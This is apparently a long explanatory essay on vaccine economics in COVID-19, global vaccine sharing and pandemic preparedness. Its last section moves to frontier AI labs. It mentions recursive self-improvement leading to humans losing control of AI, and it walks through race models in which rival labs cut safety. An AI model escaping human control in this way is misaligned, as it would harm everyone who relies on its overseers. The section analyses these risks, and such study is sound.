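These commitments come to about $10.8 billion. According to Exemplars in Global Health, the US government made $18 billion available in total. Britain spent billions of pounds on advance orders, trials and factories. Germany put nearly €1 billion into the mRNA companies BioNTech and CureVac in 2020.

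A development grant pays for a company's work whether or not the vaccine succeeds, while an advance purchase commitment can leave the risk of failure with the company. Pfizer's contract promised payment only for doses of an authorised vaccine, but the company could invest in factories knowing that it had a buyer if the vaccine succeeded.

Pfizer took orders from governments but declined money for development. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to spare its scientists the bureaucracy of government funding. Bollyky and colleagues think the choice may also have helped Pfizer avoid some of the restrictions and criticism that other companies faced. The vaccine still depended on public money, because BioNTech, which invented it, had accepted German grants and European loans.

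In May 2021 Pfizer expected to sell $26 billion worth of its vaccine that year, more than any drug had ever earned in a year. It sold about $37 billion worth, and about $38 billion in 2022. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, sold about $18 billion worth in each of those years. Companies whose vaccines were late or performed poorly earned much less. CureVac's vaccine prevented fewer than half of the cases in its final trial, and the company withdrew it from review in October 2021.

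### The case for building factories that may never be used

The economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and several colleagues argued in 2020 that governments should spend much more on factories for vaccines that might fail. A short version of their argument, published by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, estimates that the ideal worldwide investment was about $145 billion and that half as much would still bring large benefits. At the time, world leaders had pledged $8 billion to an international partnership for vaccines, drugs and tests. The article also estimates that the world was losing $375 billion in wealth every month, and that fewer than one in ten vaccines or drugs that enter human trials win approval.

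An example with these two figures shows why the ideal sum is so large. Suppose each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, and a factory for one candidate costs $10 billion and can supply the world. If the candidate succeeds, having its factory ready brings vaccination forward by three months, which is worth $1,125 billion (3 × $375 billion). The first factory therefore has an expected benefit of $112.5 billion, more than 11 times its cost.

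A second factory matters only if the first candidate fails, so each additional factory is worth less. The expected benefit of the nth, in billions of dollars, is

0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 1,125.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit of the last factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $112.5 billion |
| 5 | 41% | $73.8 billion |
| 10 | 65% | $43.6 billion |
| 20 | 88% | $15.2 billion |
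| 23 | 91% | $11.1 billion |
| 24 | 92% | $9.97 billion |

Society should build 23 factories, although it will need at most one. But if having a factory ready would bring a company an extra $30 billion in profit after a success, the expected profit is $3 billion, so the company would not spend $10 billion before seeing the trial results. It would build early only if somebody else carried most of the risk.

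Companies received only a small part of the value they created. Bollyky and colleagues report Kremer's later estimate that early vaccination brought worldwide benefits of $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course. In its first order, the United States paid Pfizer $19.50 a dose, or $39 for a two-dose course, less than 1 per cent of the estimated benefit per course.

The example exaggerates in some respects. Nearly all the leading vaccines used the spike protein, so if the spike had been a poor choice, most would have failed together. A failure rate based on all kinds of drugs was also too pessimistic. All six candidates in the American portfolio eventually won authorisation somewhere, though two came too late to make much difference. If each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of success, only the first six factories in the example repay their cost. But no single factory could supply the world,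 and doses remained scarce for most of 2021, so extra capacity would have been valuable even for vaccines that were sure to work.

Kremer also calculated that Operation Warp Speed, which cost $13 billion, paid for itself in 12 hours. At SIEPR's rate of $375 billion a month, that would have taken about a day. The estimate depends on how one values lives and lost output, but the programme would still have been a bargain if the true benefit were a hundred times smaller.

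### Why racing mostly helped

A government that ordered a vaccine in the summer of 2020 could hope to use it within a year, so paying for it took little patience, and even a high discount rate would have reduced its value only slightly. Canada, by contrast, would have had to wait years for its cod to recover if it had accepted a lower quota in 1989. The people paying for the vaccines were also at risk from the virus themselves, whereas most of the people who will benefit from a stable climate are not yet born.

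Competition between laboratories, unlike competition between fishing fleets, was at worst wasteful, because one good vaccine would help everyone no matter how many others failed. The winner could sell its vaccine to frightened governments, so few laboratories wanted to leave the work to rivals, even though theory predicts this for goods that only one producer needs to supply. Leaf (2020), in *‘The whole world is coming together’*, counted nearly 200 candidates in September 2020, with 39 in human trials and nine in the final phase.

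Speed could still have done harm if companies had sold a vaccine before testing it properly. One dangerous vaccine might have turned people against all the others. In this respect the companies did face a collective action problem, because the first to launch would have kept the profits from launching early, while the loss of trust would have hurt the whole industry.

### Did anyone give something up?

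Most participants gave up little, because they were paid to do what the public needed. Four episodes look more like restraint or sacrifice.

| | Publishing the genome | The companies' safety pledge | AstraZeneca's no-profit price | Sharing information about antibody factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a gain within reach? | Yes, a short head start | Possibly, an earlier launch | Yes, a higher price | Not much |
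| Did the actor know it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a rival take it? | Yes | Yes, if regulators let it | No, the savings went to buyers | Partly |
| Did the benefit come later, or to others? | To others | Later, and largely to others | To others | Soon, and partly to the companies |
| Was the actor compelled or paid? | No | Partly, by regulators | Partly, by its agreement with Oxford | No |

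Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus's genome by 5 January 2020. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. On 11 January Zhang let a colleague in Australia, Edward Holmes, post the genome online, and the next day the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". Other Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the genome and shared their versions at about the same time. Chinese vaccine makers lost any head start they might have had, though it would probably have been short because the virus was already spreading abroad and foreign scientists could soon have sequenced it from their own patients. Zhang's decision comes closest to costly restraint in the full sense, although he risked his career more than any commercial advantage.

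In the safety pledge of 8 September 2020, the heads of nine companies promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation for a vaccine only after a final-phase trial had shown that it was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The text is in BioNTech's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020).

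President Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November, and the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said that the agency might authorise one before the full trial results were in. Dyer's BMJ news report *Covid-19* cited a poll in which 78 per cent of Americans worried that politics was driving the approval process. Each company wanted people to trust vaccines and had reason to fear that a rival would take advantage of a lax regulator. The pledge gave each some assurance that the others would not, which is the remedy for a stag hunt.

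The companies probably gave up little by signing the pledge. The front-runners, Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech and AstraZeneca, had already started their large trials, and a company that applied without results might have found few people willing to take its vaccine. Dyer points out that the pledge did not commit them to publish their trial data, and that they could still apply before the scheduled end of a trial if the early results were good. In October the FDA made the promise easier to keep by asking for at least two months of safety data on half the participants after their last dose. This rule applied to every applicant in the United States, whether or not it had signed.

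The pledge did not cover Russia, which had approved a vaccine in August before starting its final trial. BGR reports that China had allowed emergency use of three candidates still in late-stage trials. The signatories would have lost more by waiting if those vaccines had been competing for the same customers.

Caution did slow AstraZeneca. DW's *COVID vaccine producers pledge to stick to normal rules* (2020) reported the day after the pledge that the company had suspended its trials because a participant had developed an unexplained illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one did not restart until late October, when Pfizer and Moderna were close to having results. Such pauses are normal in trials, however, and regulators decided when the American one could restart.

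AstraZeneca also made the largest financial sacrifice. It had agreed with Oxford to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and to keep doing so in poorer countries afterwards. The American order cost about $4 a dose, roughly a fifth of what Pfizer charged. AstraZeneca reported vaccine sales of about $4 billion in 2021, although it and its partners supplied more than 2 billion doses. Charging $5 more for each of 2 billion doses would have brought in another $10 billion. AstraZeneca might not have been able to charge that much everywhere, because its vaccine had done less well in trials than the mRNA vaccines and caused rare but dangerous blood clots.

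AstraZeneca had accepted these terms to get the vaccine, and governments covered much of its risk. Giving up profit also didn't help its competitors, since a low price can win customers from them. In November 2021 the company began taking a modest profit on new orders. Johnson & Johnson had also promised a no-profit price during the emergency.

The fourth episode concerned treatments, not vaccines. In July 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told six companies, including AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly and GSK, that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about factories, spare capacity and raw materials for COVID-19 antibodies. Competition law normally makes such exchanges risky because rivals could use them to fix prices or limit output. The companies promised not to share prices or production costs, and the clearance lasted one year.

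The companies had a good reason to cooperate. One estimate put American demand for the antibodies at more than 25 million doses, nearly half as many as all the antibody treatments sold in the country in 2019. No company could make that many alone, and adapting a factory to a new antibody could take months. Each could expect to sell more of a successful treatment by using its rivals' spare capacity, so sharing was more a business deal than a sacrifice. The main obstacle was fear of prosecution, which the government could remove with a letter. Vaccine makers cooperated on similar terms. Bill Gates told Leaf that companies had probably never before lent their factories on such a scale to make vaccines they had not invented, but the factory owners expected payment.

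### How many deaths did the vaccines prevent?

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's recorded COVID-19 deaths and then ran it again without vaccines. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they also fitted the model to excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

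John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths from the start of vaccination to October 2024 (HealthDay, 2025). Their range was 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 1.1 million of the 2.5 million deaths were prevented before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021. Watson's two estimates, which cover roughly the same pre-Omicron period, are about 13 and 18 times as high as that 1.1 million.

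Much of the gap comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. The deaths that vaccination directly prevents are roughly

people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × vaccine effectiveness.

Suppose one researcher assumes that 60 per cent of people would have caught the virus, that 1 per cent of them would have died and that the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths. That gives 5,400 deaths prevented per million people vaccinated. Another assumes 20, 0.5 and 75 per cent, and gets 750. The results differ by a factor of seven, although no assumption differs by more than a factor of three.

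Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20 per cent of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before Omicron, and that the vaccines prevented 75 per cent of deaths in that period. They also used lower death rates than Watson's team. They counted only vaccinated people, leaving out unvaccinated people who escaped infection because others were less likely to pass the virus on. But in Watson's model, direct protection accounts for 79 per cent of the deaths prevented, so this omission explains only a small part of the gap between the two estimates.

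Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines. But many governments relaxed their rules because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept more restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home, so vaccines probably prevented fewer deaths than Watson and colleagues estimated. The extra restrictions would also have done harm that a count of deaths doesn't include.

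Other studies cast doubt on both estimates. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* finds that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which exceeds Ioannidis's figure for the whole world up to then. CIDRAP reports an estimate that vaccines directly saved 1.4 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, while Watson's lower estimate for the wider European region is 4.3 million in the first year alone. The USC Schaeffer Center describes a study that found vaccines prevented about 2.4 million deaths in 141 countries between January and August 2021. A first-year total of several million fits these results better than 1 million or 20 million.

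### Could it have been faster?

The vaccine Moderna sold in December was the one it had designed in January. Critics therefore argue that it took most of the year to find out that an existing vaccine worked. Some wanted challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers the vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial needs perhaps a hundred people, and researchers don't have to wait for them to catch the virus by chance. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young people might not apply to the elderly. Researchers would still have needed a large trial to look for rarer side effects. Britain did not approve the first COVID-19 challenge study until February 2021, and that study did not test a vaccine.

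Others blame the regulators. Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November and received authorisation three weeks later, nine days after Britain had authorised the vaccine. By then, more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day.

An earlier decision would have helped only if doses had been available. Operation Warp Speed had aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of December it had distributed about 12 million, and Americans had received fewer than 3 million of them. The shortfall supports the economists' argument for more factories, although the number of unused doses shows that production was not the only problem.

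The longest delay came before the pandemic. SARS had shown in 2003 that a new coronavirus could kill people on several continents, but interest faded once the outbreak ended. By 2016 a team in Texas led by Peter Hotez had made a SARS vaccine that was ready for human trials, but could not find anyone to pay for them. The vaccine might not have worked against the new virus, but testing it would have given researchers a start. Governments and companies that spent billions in 2020 had been unwilling to spend a few million when the danger was remote and there were no customers.

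## Sharing vaccines between countries and preparing for the next pandemic

Unlike the recipe for a vaccine, which everyone can use, a dose can go to only one person. Early in 2021, a government that gave doses away therefore made its own citizens wait longer for theirs. The governments that had paid generously for research mostly kept the first doses at home.

### The plan for COVAX

In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and two partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. The partners were Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Governments would pool their money and buy from many manufacturers. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX would then share out the doses in proportion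 to population until each country had enough for a fifth of its people, mainly health workers and the elderly.

COVAX's organisers wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 influenza pandemic, when poorer countries had to wait for rich ones to donate vaccines they no longer needed. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. MSF (2021), the medical charity, quotes Gavi calling it "the only true global solution".

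Rich countries were supposed to join COVAX partly for insurance, in case the vaccines they had ordered themselves failed. But this insurance was worth little to countries that could afford several contracts. If each vaccine has a 50 per cent chance of success, a country with contracts for four of them has a 94 per cent chance that at least one will work. By the time COVAX's design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy vaccines through it.

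To attract rich countries, COVAX let countries that paid for their own doses decline particular vaccines and order enough for up to half of their people. Many people considered these terms unfair, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned. The evaluation concludes that COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to make separate deals, but not so many or so quickly.

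### Separate contracts and India's export halt

By early 2021 Canada had contracts and options for about 400 million doses, more than ten per resident. It had ordered so many because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. When several did, the countries that had ordered early had first claim on far more doses than they needed. COVAX had little cash in 2020 because many donors needed months to approve their contributions. Cooper and colleagues could not establish how much this shortage of cash delayed COVAX's deliveries.

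For its poorer members, COVAX relied mainly on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. COVAX's first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. In March, as a severe wave of infections began in India, the Indian government halted most exports. India had already sent more than 60 million doses abroad, and it had a stronger excuse than countries that were stockpiling. But Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped pay to expand the Serum Institute's factories to supply poorer countries in general, and for most of 2021 the extra doses went to Indians.

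Other producers restricted exports too. The European Union began requiring permits in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. A complete ban would have been risky for any producer, because Pfizer's vaccine needed materials and components from 19 countries, and those countries could have retaliated.

In January 2021 COVAX expected to have 640 million doses by June, but it delivered only 105 million, according to Verdict. By September it had raised more than $10 billion, signed contracts for up to 4.5 billion doses and delivered 240 million, according to Gavi (2021). It then cut its forecast for the year from 1.9 billion to 1.4 billion, according to *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target* (Paton, 2021). By the end of the year it had delivered just under 1 billion. The poorer members received 833 million of these,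 close to the 950 million planned for them, but most arrived in the last few months.

The table combines vaccination rates from Watson and colleagues, who left out China, with COVAX's share of each group's supply, from Cooper and colleagues.

| Countries' income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Share of 2021 supply that came from COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 1.3% |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 2% if they paid for themselves, 37% if donors paid |
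| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 38%, excluding India |
| Low | 3.6% | 79% |

The poorest countries depended on COVAX for most of their doses, so its delays hurt them most. Doses often arrived late or with little warning, and some countries had to throw away vaccines that were about to expire, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021).

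### How many deaths would sharing have prevented?

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) models the epidemic in 152 countries. It fits the model to estimates of each country's infections and deaths, then changes which countries receive the vaccines while keeping the world's supply fixed. In the most generous scenario, countries pooled all their doses from the start of 2021 and divided them according to how many people each still had to vaccinate. In the model, this prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year. Deaths fell by 39 per cent in low-income countries but rose by 22 per cent in high-income ones.

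Full sharing would therefore have required a sacrifice from rich countries. They could have reduced it by keeping restrictions in place for longer, though this would have caused other harm. In the model, combining full sharing with longer restrictions lowers global deaths from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, or by roughly 3.6 million. This larger estimate is less reliable because it depends on the assumption that fewer infections would have prevented the Delta variant from arising, when Delta had already appeared in India by late 2020, before there were any doses to share.

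Watson and colleagues estimated how many more deaths would have been prevented if every country had met the official vaccination targets. Their calculation added doses in countries that had fallen short, without taking any from other countries. Fully vaccinating 20 per cent of eligible people in COVAX's poorer members would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and fully vaccinating 40 per cent in every country would have prevented about 599,000. These estimates are lower than Moore's partly because the targets were modest, and partly because the calculation kept each country's actual timetable, so most of the extra doses still came late.

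*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 poorer countries during the first months of vaccination and finds that receiving the same number of doses as early as rich countries did would have prevented 6 to 50 per cent of deaths, depending on the country.

### Should governments have put their own citizens first?

Voters elect a government to protect them, and they had paid for many of these vaccines through their taxes. Few people would expect a health minister to let elderly citizens die so that people abroad could be vaccinated sooner. But a government's duty to put its citizens first need not cover every dose. In 2021 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and several colleagues proposed that a government could keep enough doses to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, and should then release the rest.

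Moore's model suggests that a compromise of this kind could have achieved much of the benefit of sharing vaccines immediately. In the model, the benefits were largest when countries shared immediately or after vaccinating their people aged 65 and over. The benefits were much smaller when countries waited until they had vaccinated everyone over 40, because many poor countries had already had large outbreaks by then.

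Some economists argued that sharing would have paid for itself. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that every dollar advanced economies spent on vaccinating poorer countries saved the advanced economies $28 in economic losses. All advanced economies share that benefit, whoever pays, so each has some reason to leave the spending to others. But a country would still gain by paying alone if it received more than one twenty-eighth of the benefit, or about 3.6 per cent. The United States and several other large economies would have received well over that share.

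Free riding therefore can't fully explain why the largest economies did not do more. In early 2021, governments could not quickly buy doses that manufacturers had already promised to someone else. The estimate is also an average, so it doesn't show that giving up a particular early dose would have been worth it. A minister who gave doses away would have faced angry voters immediately, while the economic benefits would have come later and been hard to trace to that decision.

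### Was there simply too little vaccine?

Another defence of rich countries is that the main problem was too little production. In *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023) found that dividing the existing doses equally would not have stopped the pandemic. To stop it, the world would have needed to vaccinate 32 per cent more people with an equal division, compared with 60 per cent more with the actual one. This supports the case for building more factories in 2020, which would have eased the conflict over who was vaccinated first.

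But stopping the pandemic is much harder than protecting the people most likely to die. By 25 October 2021 manufacturers had delivered 7.8 billion doses, about one for every person alive. Resolve to Save Lives' *Science Review* (2021) calculates that distributing doses evenly could have covered more than half of every country's population, including everyone at high risk. It calls supply the biggest barrier to vaccinating more of the world, but by then poor countries were short of vaccine largely because other countries had bought it.

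In 2022 COVAX had more doses than it could use, partly because rich countries donated so many, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Yet 34 countries with coverage below 10 per cent needed special help to speed up vaccination. Trevor Zimmer, who helped lead the office managing COVAX's delivery work, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that donated doses came in unpredictable quantities and expired quickly. By the time they arrived, false rumours had spread and many people cared more about other diseases. Sending the same doses a year earlier would probably have achieved more, though some countries would still have lacked the staff and refrigerators to use them.

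### The patent waiver

Rich countries could also have shared the right to make vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. Drug companies, the European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed this. They argued that a waiver would discourage future investment, and that the real obstacles were scarce materials and a lack of expertise. In May 2021 the Biden administration unexpectedly supported a waiver for vaccines.

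In June 2022 the organisation's members agreed on a much narrower measure. For five years, developing countries could let local firms make and export COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent. The measure did not oblige companies to teach anyone how to make the vaccines, and by then the world had a surplus of doses. No country is known to have used it. Members did not agree to extend it to treatments and tests.

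Moderna's experience suggests that patents were not the main obstacle, at least for mRNA vaccines. The company promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but nobody brought a copy to market while doses were scarce. A South African company, Afrigen, reproduced the vaccine in its laboratory in early 2022 without Moderna's help. AstraZeneca, by contrast, gave the Serum Institute a licence and technical help, and the institute made more than a billion doses by the end of 2021.

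Sharing expertise would have hurt the mRNA companies more than temporarily losing patent rights. They hoped to use the same methods for cancer and influenza, and a rival that learned the methods would have kept that knowledge after the pandemic. Governments could have made sharing a condition of their grants and orders in 2020, when companies needed the money, but they mostly did not.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

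The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its most important idea is that countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. WHO would then have a claim on doses before a shortage began, instead of having to compete for them during one, as COVAX did.

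Indonesia had shown why such an exchange might be necessary when it stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a system for influenza, in which manufacturers sign contracts promising part of what they produce in a future pandemic.

The new agreement left the details of its exchange to an annex, which countries must finish before they can sign and ratify the agreement. Developing countries want every user of the samples or sequences to register and sign an enforceable contract. Developed countries have resisted this, and some have asked for anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Anonymous access speeds up research, but it also makes free riding easy, because WHO can't deny sequences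 to a company that refuses to share its vaccines.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and failed to reach consensus in July. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that positions were moving closer after another round in September, although countries were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. In November, countries reaffirmed that they aim to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

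The United States will probably not be among them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to leave WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His administration has instead sought pathogen samples through health deals with individual countries. These deals give those countries an alternative to the WHO exchange and weaken their bargaining position as a group.

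American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government could stop them from exporting doses in an emergency, as India did with the Serum Institute. The agreement has no penalty like the ozone treaty's trade bans. The promised 20 per cent would therefore be least reliable in an emergency, unless factories in several countries could supply the doses.

### What preparedness costs and what governments have spent

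WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would cost the world about $31 billion a year, including at least $10 billion in new international aid. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, not counting the value of the lives lost.

Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from the history of epidemics, that the chance of a pandemic on this scale is about 2 per cent a year. The expected loss is then $276 billion a year (0.02 × $13.8 trillion), so spending $31 billion pays for itself if it reduces that loss by at least 11 per cent. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the reduction has to be about 22 per cent.

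It is hard to know whether the money would achieve this. In 2019 a well-known index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. But early vaccination was worth so much in 2021 that having factories and trials ready to start would probably justify a large part of the cost.

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a post on an online forum, compares what governments promised with what they provided. Its figures are approximate.

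| Programme | Planned or promised | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan of 2022 | $88.2 billion | About $0.8 billion |
| EU health emergency authority, 2022–27 | €4.5 billion | About €3.6 billion in four instalments, the last only €0.36 billion |
| Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

The title of *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* is too harsh, as several readers commented. The Pandemic Fund received what donors had pledged, although this is less than a third of the new aid that WHO and the World Bank wanted in a single year. The American plan was a request that Congress never approved, so the government did not take back money it had already granted. The United States also kept funding older biodefence programmes.

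In 2025, however, it did cancel existing work. In May the health department ended a contract worth several hundred million dollars for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In August it announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money would go to other methods.

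The vaccines continued to protect well against severe illness, although their protection against infection faded within months and new variants partly escaped it. The strongest reason to fund mRNA was how quickly mRNA vaccines had been developed in 2020. CEPI, another funder, later rescued at least one project by agreeing to pay up to $54 million towards the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine.

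### Why interest faded, and what improved

If the risk of such a pandemic is 2 per cent a year, a government with a four-year term has a 92 per cent chance of leaving office before the next one. It would pay for preparations that a successor would probably use, and few voters would know if those preparations stopped an outbreak early. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters' impatience therefore seems to explain low spending on preparedness better than doubts about whether it works.

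COVID-19 also left many people tired of hearing about pandemics or distrustful of vaccines and health officials. Governments had new worries, including inflation and the war in Ukraine. One reader of the forum post doubted that the public had ever wanted preparedness much, even during the pandemic. That seems plausible, since the emergency spending of 2020 mostly paid for protection that voters would receive within months.

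Some improvements have lasted. Regulators and companies now have experience of testing vaccines quickly, and more countries monitor sewage for viruses. Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025 and added a new level of alert for pandemic emergencies. Gavi set up a fund of up to $500 million to buy vaccines at the start of an outbreak, which COVAX could not do. It also set up a programme of up to $1.2 billion to support vaccine factories in Africa.

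An mpox outbreak soon tested the new arrangements. Rich countries had vaccinated people at risk during an earlier outbreak in 2022, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the worst-affected country, where the disease had been killing children for years, received its first doses only in September 2024, two years later. That month Gavi used its new fund to order 500,000 more doses. The fund let Gavi pay much sooner than COVAX had been able to.

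## AI companies: promises to slow down and what they have cost

Racing to develop a COVID-19 vaccine was fairly safe because regulators in most countries checked the trial results before a company could sell one. Frontier AI companies, which train AI models that are among the most capable yet, still decide largely for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Several of their leaders say the industry is moving too fast, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and fall behind its competitors.

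Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. People could lose control of such systems before learning how to make them safe. Many in the industry now favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

### Why racing teams cut corners

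*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

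A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The added danger subtracts only 0.005, because it matters only in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway.

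Both teams therefore cut safety. As they do, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, a team that cut another 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so both stop there. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. These figures use the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

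| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader takes more risks if it knows a rival is close. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 per cent chance.

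Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

Teams in the model can't make promises or check whether others keep them. The model therefore covers the effects of knowing teams' capabilities, but not of knowing whether they keep their promises, so it isn't an argument against letting inspectors into AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to reach agreements.

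They suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging. OpenAI once promised something close to this. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI before it does. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

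### Whether danger to the winner changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines when rivals in such a race could cooperate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The report models the race as a game between two countries, but the same reasoning can apply to two companies.

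Each player either keeps a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from a catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower player still has a probability x, below one half, of being first. A player that accelerates while its rival keeps a normal pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c.

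Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. The table shows one player's expected payoffs for two values of c.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Only this player accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, the game is a stag hunt, because a player does better to keep a normal pace if the rival does. To choose the normal pace, the player needs to be at least 60 per cent confident (24/40) that the rival will do the same.

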